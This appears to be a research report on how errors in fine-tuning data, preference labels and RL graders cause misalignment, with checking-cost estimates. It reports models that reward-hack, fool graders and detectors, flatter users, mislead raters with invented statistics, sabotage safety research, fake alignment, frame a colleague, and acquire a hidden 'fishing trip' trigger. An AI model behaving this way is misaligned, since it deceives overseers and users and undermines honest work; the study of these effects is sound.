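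They also built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other dishes were safe. After training on a mix with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as before on a truthfulness test. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the same message about a road trip. The model had acquired something like a hidden trigger, although the people who wrote the recipes had not specified one.

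The threshold therefore depends on the data, the test and what counts as misaligned. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes experiments in maths, coding and medicine in which misaligned samples making up 1–5% of the data were enough to cause substantial dishonesty, including on unrelated subjects. Reducing the share of bad samples made the dishonesty less severe but did not eliminate it. Dishonesty is a broader category than the malicious or illegal suggestions OpenAI counted, which may explain part of the difference.

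### The model and the length of training

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, twice each, and compared them with models trained on secure code. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once.

The researchers tested saved versions of each model during training. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last saved version without it had trained for 8 to 36 steps. At 128 examples per step, that is about 1,000 to 4,600 wrong examples, a wide range given that the data was the same.

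By that point, the models had learned an average of 93% of what they would eventually learn about writing insecure code, so stopping early prevented misalignment with little loss of task performance. But a developer who doesn't know that the data is faulty has no obvious reason to stop early unless it tests for misalignment during training. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the usual value also reduced misalignment, by about three quarters, and kept nearly all of the task performance.

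Smaller models can also become misaligned. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after fine-tuning on narrow datasets other than insecure code. Insecure code seems to be a relatively weak cause of misalignment.

### Repairing the damage later

Checking training data would matter less if good data could cheaply undo the effects of bad data. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, which makes 140 examples although the researchers report 120, only 0.1% of its answers, a single ambiguous case, still counted as misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%. At $45 per expert-written reply, as in the earlier example, 140 replies would cost $6,300.

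Later studies make this repair look less complete. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless replies, it did well on the standard questions. But when they asked for answers in the Python format, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models and found that the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in reply length. Some of the apparent repair may come from the style of the new data rather than its correctness.

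*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested other repairs, which train a model to be consistent across different versions of a prompt or answer. These methods usually reduced emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy in most runs.

### Mistakes that nobody made on purpose

In all these experiments, the researchers chose or produced the bad data deliberately. A tired expert's mistakes are usually smaller and scattered among correct replies. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of an error matters. They fine-tuned the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. After training on the mildest maths errors, 4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst. For one problem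 with the answer 108, a mildly wrong reply gives 110, while a severely wrong one reaches 240 by misreading several of the numbers.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the misalignment comes from training a model to state things it represents as false. To test this, they taught a model false versions of 12 recent news events in two ways. One dataset gave the false version as the answer, and the other described a coherent world in which it was true. The coherent-world dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and it also led the model to represent the false claim more fully as true.

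If they are right, ordinary mistakes should do little harm to alignment, because they are fairly plausible to a model. For example, an answer key that omits −3 is incomplete but not absurd. The same key might do more harm to a stronger model, which is more confident that −3 belongs there, but the researchers have not tested this.

Their results also show that safety filters are a poor substitute for checking correctness. A standard safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-news dataset, and a language model looking for harmful content flagged at most 1.2%, but each flagged at least 76% of overtly harmful medical and financial advice.

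Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about natural errors. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people. The flawed datasets included 6,000 insecure functions from real programs and about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions. As long as the models remained coherent, fewer than 1% of their answers were misaligned.

Models that became incoherent gave some misaligned answers, but training on good human data had nearly the same effect as training on bad data. For example, a model trained on ordinary Python functions gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, including telling one user to urinate on the lawn to assert dominance over a neighbour. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human text before training, both incoherence and misalignment fell. An unfamiliar writing style therefore seems to have contributed more to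 both problems than the errors did.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. The incoherence set in after only 5 to 10 training steps, so the models that were still coherent had probably seen few of the wrong answers. Results also differed for a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which was already misaligned in 7% of its answers. Training it on harmless human data raised that rate to as much as three times the original, which checking the data for errors would not have prevented.

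Learning to cheat on programming tests had a different effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 solutions that passed by altering or skipping the tests, or by writing the expected answers into the code. They also examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time in reinforcement learning. Both models were more likely than comparison models to answer confidently when they lacked the tools they needed, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. A developer that used only the main misalignment test would have missed this, because both models scored zero on it.

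Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested filtering on UltraChat, a widely used dataset of chatbot conversations, without adding errors to it. They built a system that reads training data and predicts whether it will cause misalignment, then used it to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 conversations that had passed OpenAI's content filter. On multiple-choice questions, the resulting models were less misaligned than models trained on all 1,000. Removing the same number at random gave mixed results, but sometimes worked as well. In longer simulated conversations, GPT-4.1's misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the unfiltered data, a difference within the margin of error.

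Some training data causes misalignment without containing factual errors. In an experiment in *Position* (2026), models trained on unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and models trained on scatological ones did so 4.5% of the time. Fact-checking would not have ruled out those examples, but a developer could still have asked whether they were suitable for training an assistant.

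### Where a developer should spend its checking budget

These results support checking advice before code, since insecure code had to make up three times as large a share of the data as wrong health advice to cause misalignment. They also support checking the data used late in training, as Wang and colleagues recommend. This makes sense if later examples can suppress the effects of earlier ones, because no later data would suppress the effects of errors in the last dataset. The repair experiments suggest that a few hundred examples at that stage can noticeably change behaviour.

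If an expert charges $45 to work out each answer independently, as in the earlier example, checking all 6,000 replies costs $270,000, while checking a random sample of 300 costs $13,500. If the sample contains six errors, the error rate across all the replies is probably below 4%. That is probably low enough to avoid misaligning the model if the errors are ordinary mistakes spread evenly across subjects, though a developer may still want a lower rate for accuracy.

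The fish recipes are a reason to sample each subject separately, because the overall error rate can be acceptable even when most replies in one subject are wrong. Suppose the dataset covers 20 subjects and the developer pays $18,000 to check 20 replies from each. If a quarter of the replies in one subject are wrong, the sample from that subject has about a 0.3% chance of missing them all. The developer should also test the finished model with prompts that resemble each part of the training data, which costs far less than expert review.

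None of these experiments establishes a safe rate for deliberately harmful replies. If such replies make up 1% of the data, the lowest share in the experiments that found substantial dishonesty, a sample of 300 still has about a 5% chance of containing none. For data from an untrusted source, the developer has to check who wrote the replies as well as whether they are right.

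## What happens when human preference labels go unchecked?

A preference label records only which of two replies a rater liked better, so a reviewer cannot spot a wrong label by looking for a false statement in it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a wrong label also affects the model's behaviour only indirectly, through the reward model.

### From label to behaviour

The first section's formula for the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B is called the Bradley–Terry model:

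p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the scores r_A and r_B to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. A label for A raises A's lead in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability that A is preferred, and a label for B lowers it in proportion to p. Suppose A is better and already leads by 2, so p is 88%. Another correct label raises the lead with a strength of 0.12, while a flipped label lowers it with a strength of 0.88, more than seven times as much.

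If a share ε of the labels on such pairs is flipped, the pushes balance when A's lead is

ln((1 − ε) / ε).

With 10% of the labels flipped at random, the better reply's lead settles at 2.2, and with 40% flipped, it settles at 0.4. Random flips weaken the preference for the better reply but don't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the labels.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of training that multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × r), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reply's score, and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

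Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model initially agrees with it 20% of the time. For simplicity, assume all agreeing replies get one score and all corrections get another.

| Strength of training (β) | False agreement if 40% of labels are wrong | False agreement if 60% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 3% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 94% |

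Strong training almost eliminates false agreement even when 40% of the labels are wrong, but makes it the normal response when 60% are wrong. A dataset can therefore have quite a high overall error rate without much harm to behaviour, but even a low rate can be harmful if most of the errors fall on one kind of prompt.

### What a second opinion buys

If three independent raters are each right with probability q, their majority is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). The first row of the table uses the 10% error rate from the earlier example, and the other rows use higher error rates at the same price of $15 per label.

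| Accuracy of each rater | Accuracy of the majority | Errors removed per 1,000 pairs | Cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 72 | $417 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 96 | $313 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 48 | $625 |

Voting is least useful when raters are only slightly better than chance. Nearly 40 raters with 60% accuracy would be needed to match three with 80%. A developer with such weak raters would probably do better to write clearer instructions or hire people who know the subject.

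These figures are for raters who make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that each rater is right 80% of the time, but all of them choose the worse reply on one pair in ten because it flatters the user. If their other mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 86.9% of the time, and no panel can do better than 90%. The shared mistakes make up half of one rater's errors but 76% of the majority's. Because the raters are unanimous on these pairs, a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality will trust these labels the most.

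Working conditions could also produce shared mistakes. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that sustained stress may change which replies raters reward, and that the judgments of raters under the same conditions may shift in the same direction. This is still a hypothesis. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain concerns people who moderate harmful content, with less about people who rank replies.

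Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that correlation between raters reduces the number of independent opinions. By a standard statistical formula, n raters whose judgements have a correlation of ρ are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters, so three raters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5. Gupta and Joshi report that nine judge models were worth two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

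### What audits of real labels find

Estimates of label noise in public preference datasets range from under 2% to almost half. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked five such datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP.

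The two highest figures are hard to take literally. If 48% of the labels in SHP were wrong, the labels would be barely more informative than coin flips. A flagged label may be hard to predict rather than wrong. Pan and colleagues also count each reply as a separate item, which probably makes the labels look noisier, because a good reply can be rejected when the other reply is better.

How often labels appear wrong depends heavily on how they are checked. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared the labels in five open datasets with the scores of a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model preferred the chosen reply in only 70–80% of pairs. The resulting 20–30% disagreement rate for UltraFeedback is several times Pan and colleagues' estimate. Agreement was higher in the fifth dataset, which consists of code, and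 Djuhera and colleagues suggest this is because a missing feature or a syntax error makes the better reply easier to identify.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless models. For each pair in the test split, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts and measured how showing a model one of these neighbours changed the probability it gave to the recorded label. They flagged the 450 most extreme of the 8,552 pairs and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each with the neighbour that contradicted it most.

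Gemini confirmed 191 errors, some of them in the neighbours of the flagged pairs rather than in the pairs themselves. Song and colleagues then gave the same comparisons to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38.

In one of the errors Gemini confirmed, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive. The human label ranks a reply suggesting that they try driving to find out above one that advises against driving if they feel drunk and offers to call a taxi.

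The audit does not give a total number of wrong labels for the whole test split. Gemini also found fault with 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 31.5% of the flagged ones. Applied to all 8,552 pairs, 18.4% would be about 1,570 wrong labels. If all three arbitrators confirmed a fifth of those, as they did with the 191 that Gemini faulted, the total would be about 310. Song and colleagues say the arbitrators differ mainly in how readily they call a label wrong.

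### When is a label an error?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some labels may be neither right nor wrong, because the rater had no real preference. They looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once in two public datasets. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings between user and model at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a model's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another.

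Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14, depending on which consideration came to mind. Another four looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one reflected a real but unsettled view. These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how many labels in general lack a preference behind them.

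Careless rating could also explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to essentially the same request in more technical language. That could still be a lapse of attention, since the second version takes more effort to understand.

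A developer could learn more by asking the same rater again, which costs no more than asking a new one. A rater who changes their answer probably had no firm preference. If two raters give different answers and both stick to them, they disagree. If a rater sticks to an answer that the facts or instructions rule out, the label is an error. The drunk-driving label is an error by that standard, no matter how many people would give it.

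Majority votes distort real disagreement by turning a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose 60% of people prefer short replies. If the developer keeps every individual label, the Bradley–Terry model gives short replies a lead of 0.4. If the developer records only each 40-person panel's majority vote, about 90% of the labels favour short replies and the lead grows to 2.2.

Filtering out inconsistent raters also changes whose views count. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Consistent raters aren't necessarily more accurate, since someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether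 this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

### Does cleaning the labels help?

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data. In their main experiments, they trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset, then scored the trained model's replies with a separate reward model. The most consistent method scored each pair of replies with six other reward models and removed the pair if more than half of them gave the higher score to the reply labeled as worse. The table compares removing these pairs with flipping their labels.

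| Dataset | Score without cleaning | Score after removing disputed pairs | Score after flipping disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the disputed pairs helped on all four datasets, while on three of them flipping the labels was worse than leaving them unchanged. Yeh and Li read 50 of the disputed pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many where a vague prompt had led to poor replies, which flipping the label doesn't improve.

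Flipping disputed labels is also riskier than removing them. Removing a correct label loses one example, but flipping it creates an error, so flipping reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the disputed labels are wrong. In Song and colleagues' audit of the HH-RLHF training data, the arbitrator found fault with only 32% of the flagged pairs.

Song and colleagues flipped a label only after an arbitrator confirmed it was wrong, and removed a pair when the arbitrator found both of its labels faulty. A model trained on the repaired data agreed with 69.0% of the test labels, up from 68.5%. Removing nearly every flagged pair without consulting an arbitrator gave 68.8%, so finding out which labels were wrong made little difference.

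The gain may be small because training already overrides many isolated errors. Late in training on the uncleaned data, the model ranked the two replies as the label did for 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of confirmed errors. It had learned the opposite of the label for most of the errors, presumably because similar pairs with correct labels outweighed them. Song and colleagues' method looks for labels that contradict those of similar pairs, and training is most likely to override these labels anyway. If raters had made the same mistake on all the similar pairs, the labels would agree and the audit would probably miss the mistake.

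Djuhera and colleagues found larger gains from a broader clean-up. They combined the best pairs from their five datasets into a collection 30% smaller than the best single dataset. Training on this collection raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on 14 benchmarks from 54.0% to 56.0%. Most of these benchmarks measure capability, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 56.8% to 63.3%. They also selected for better prompts and changed the mix of subjects, so the gains can't all be attributed to the labels.

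None of these studies shows that cleaning preference data reduces sycophancy. Yeh and Li used reward models both to clean the data and to score the results. If most reward models give flattering answers higher scores, cleaning could make a model more flattering and raise its score.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Before 2025, the main experimental evidence on approval and honesty came from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Raters then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often raters accepted a wrong result.

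| Task and source of the reward | Wrong results accepted before RLHF | Wrong results accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, users' choices on the website Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the share of correct results barely changed. The models had become more persuasive without becoming more capable, which makes this evidence about alignment. They supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read and passed all the tests the raters devised. The raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they were not putting in less effort.

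When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models were correct more often and misled raters far less. This suggests that the flawed reward, not RLHF itself, caused the problem.

Giving raters more time might not have prevented this. The people who made the judgements behind the first row had no time limit, and the resulting model still became much more misleading. The third row is weaker evidence about human labels because the researchers used simple tests instead of raters.

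### Raters who prefer agreement

Sycophancy is more directly connected to the labels. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, analyzed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

To measure how often this bias appears in reward models, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

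The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, and less sycophantic where it scored correction higher. The same reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy on most questions and increase it on the rest, and an average could hide the increase.

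Raters may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes are the bigger problem when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies. If so, developers could reduce the problem by having someone else do the labelling, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested this. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. That requires a reliable way to detect such replies, and a model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

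### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the widely used GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the update on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the previous version three days later.

The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account written a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

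This evidence comes from a real product, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the user ratings. It called its explanation an early assessment.

The checks before release had also failed. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. If users' approval had helped cause the fault, a trial that measured their approval was unlikely to reveal it. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials go well.

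Checking the ratings one by one would probably not have helped either, because a thumbs-up can accurately record that someone liked a reply. The fault lies in using it to measure whether the reply was honest or good for them. Asking more users would not show whether the ratings are fit for that purpose, because those users may like flattery too.

A more useful check would take preference pairs in which the user states a false belief and count how often the label favours the reply that agrees with the user. Checking 300 such pairs would cost $13,500, the same as the earlier sample of fine-tuning replies. If the labels favoured agreement in 40% of them, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate would probably be below half. The developer would still need to repeat the count for each important subject, because raters may share more of the user's mistakes about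 medicine than about arithmetic.

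## What do models learn from faulty reinforcement-learning tasks?

In reinforcement learning with an automatic grader, the score for each attempt changes the model directly, whereas a preference label affects a language model only through a reward model trained on many other labels. The model's attempts are also its training data, so a bad habit that earns reward early on appears more often in later attempts and earns more reward.

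### Rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones

As in the x² = 9 example, an attempt's advantage measures how its reward compares with the others in its group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug. Two succeed, one cheats by preventing the tests from running properly, and five fail without cheating. The table shows how one grading mistake changes the advantages.

| Attempt | Accurate grader | Grader rejects one real fix | Grader accepts the cheat |
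|---|---|---|---|
| One real fix | +1.73 | +2.65 | +1.29 |
| The other real fix | +1.73 | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| The cheat | −0.58 | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| Each honest failure | −0.58 | −0.38 | −0.77 |

When the grader rejects one of the two real fixes, the model can still learn from the other. Wrongly accepting the cheat encourages reward hacking, because the cheat then gets the same reward as a real fix and works more reliably. The seven honest attempts then have an average advantage of −0.18, so training discourages honest work overall, even though two of them succeeded.

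In the worst case, the grader rejects the two real fixes and accepts the cheat, so the cheat gets +2.65 and everything else gets −0.38.

For random mistakes, a simple formula gives a rough idea of the damage. If a grader rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers is

J = 1 − a − b.

In theory, a positive J slows learning, a J of zero stops it, and a negative J makes the model worse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves a J of 0.2. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without the flips. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed with only 30% of rewards flipped, so the formula is a rough guide.

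According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that grade answers against a key hardly ever accept a wrong maths answer, but they reject 7–14% of right answers in maths and 42–65% in general science. Language models used as graders more often accept wrong answers than reject right ones. One accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, and some will approve a reply containing only a colon.

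Egashira and colleagues added one fault at a time to an accurate grader of arithmetic problems. A grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to fool the language detector. Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. OLMo scored 85.6% with an accurate grader, 64.3% when the grader accepted any reply containing "Certainly", and 0.6% when the word was "python".

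Replies with "Certainly" still contained mostly correct working, while replies with "python" contained code that the model could not run, followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a pattern's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that replies containing the pattern would get from an accurate grader. Common patterns tended to cause collapse if this value was negative and to stop progress early if it was positive.

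A developer can't rely on the grader's error rate before training to predict how well the model will learn. When the grader accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, learning stalled. When it accepted only those on one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the model ended up worse, probably because the model learned to guess too high or too low.

Using an accurate grader on one training step in ten fixed most of the damage where learning had stalled, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. If the accurate grader is a person or an expensive model, using a cheap grader with a serious loophole for the other steps might therefore save only about half the cost of grading.

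Some loopholes do little harm because the model never learns to use them. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete tests for simple programs raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

### The dispute over wrong answer keys

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model, with several kinds of reward. Their results, reported in *Spurious Rewards*, seemed to make checking answer keys pointless. Training with correct keys raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, compared with 24.1 for keys listing its own common wrong answers and 21.4 for rewards assigned by coin toss.

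Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from faulty rewards, so Qwen's gains probably depended on what it had learned earlier. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often solves maths problems by writing Python code, without running it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without, and training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90%. That increase can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, the increase would add about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, and using code every time would add 11.5.

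The reported starting score may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, reports that critics put the original model's score at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. From that baseline, the gain would be about 9 points with wrong answer keys and 14 with right ones.

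Qwen may also have memorised some of the MATH-500 test. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates how meaningless rewards could bring out such memorised answers. The flawed rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a maths competition held after the models' training data ended.

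Memorisation doesn't fully explain why faulty rewards can raise scores. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised an OLMo model's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though its training prompts contained only an instruction to solve a maths problem and a string of random tokens. The model must already have had much of this ability. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* suggests that a limit on the size of training updates strengthens habits the model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards this limit mainly affects how varied the model's answers are. Either way, a rising score doesn't show that the answer keys were right.

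Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answer keys were actually right. They removed these, repeated the training and compared the results with training on correct keys. The model trained on wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested format. The gap grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. With half the keys wrong, five algorithms meant to make training more robust still left the model 3.1–7.3 points behind.

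The model earned 149% more reward from the wrong answer keys than from the right ones, because the wrong keys listed mistakes it already tended to make. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well.

Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes people had made by accident. They took 600 tasks from a public dataset in which models turn questions into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections, another verified them, and together they corrected 372 tasks. Five models with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters were 5.7–12.1% less accurate after training on the original tasks than on the corrected ones. If the work took an hour per task at $90 an hour, it would cost $54,000, and each correction would cost less than a cheap new RL task.

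*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) offers a partial answer. It also replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong ones. Qwen models still improved at maths and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Once half the answers were wrong, Qwen's results got worse on graph problems, and Llama's got worse in maths and science.

The two studies probably disagree because they make different comparisons. A model trained with mostly wrong answer keys can improve on its starting point and still do much worse than it would have done with correct ones. A lab that has paid for the computation should care about the comparison with correct keys. Gupta and Joshi think the studies disagree mainly because some flip rewards at random and others use the model's own mistakes, but that can't explain this case, since both studies used the model's own mistakes.

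Finding and removing wrong answers may be enough to keep training stable, even without correcting them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trained a model on answers chosen by a majority vote of its own attempts. The model's performance improved and then fell sharply, but it remained stable when the researchers left out the wrong answers.

All of these are results about capability, not honesty.

### When cheating spreads beyond the task

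Reinforcement learning can make models cheat more often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the closely related models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the same tasks. R1-Zero, whose training relied much more on reinforcement learning, cheated substantially more often.

A few bad examples in earlier training may prime a model to cheat in reinforcement learning. Khalifa and Khan (2026) report in *Countdown-Code* that cheating in as little as 1% of fine-tuning examples is enough for it to resurface then. By Gupta and Joshi's count, only two of the six models fine-tuned on such examples took up cheating, as did two of eight models without that fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned models that cheated lost most of their real ability to solve the tasks, while the others that cheated only stopped improving.

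In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known study of what else such models learn. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it on exploitable coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. After it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved on unrelated tests. It tried to sabotage a safety research project 12% of the time when working on the project's code. In half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned.

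The researchers could prevent most of this by stopping the cheating or by using more varied safety training. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent. Inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, cut misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. Inoculation probably works because cheating doesn't imply bad character when it's allowed. Similarly, insecure code caused no broad misalignment when the user had asked for it.

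Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment exactly because they lack Anthropic's models and tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried a version of it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Most of their models learned to cheat, but misalignment was inconsistent. The table shows all the runs in which a model learned to cheat from documents alone, but only the most misaligned of the runs in which the prompt described the cheats.

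| Model | Source of information about cheating | Average misalignment over six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, two runs | Prompt | 4.0–4.3% | 18% |
| OLMo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B, two runs | Documents | 10.0–12.8% | 39–65% |
| OLMo 32B, two runs | Documents | 5.7–6.3% | 15–25% |

In the last column's test, the model is a trading assistant that could expand its own role by fabricating evidence against a human colleague. This test accounts for most of the highest average, which would fall from 12.8% to 2.4% without it. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, changed very little when it learned to cheat from its prompt. The documents alone made two models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began, so cheating was not the only cause.

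In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions failed and cheating was rewarded. Across five runs, models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed scored much lower, as did models that received an inoculation prompt. This is the most direct evidence that repairing tasks can change behaviour as well as accuracy.

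Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance with 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view when questioned, but after learning to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never seen the documents.

Inoculation prompts may not work for every model. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit, although they agreed in a comment that their misalignment rates were too low and uncertain to show much. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can leave misalignment that appears only when prompts resemble the training data. Even when inoculation works, the developer still has a model that cheats on its tasks.

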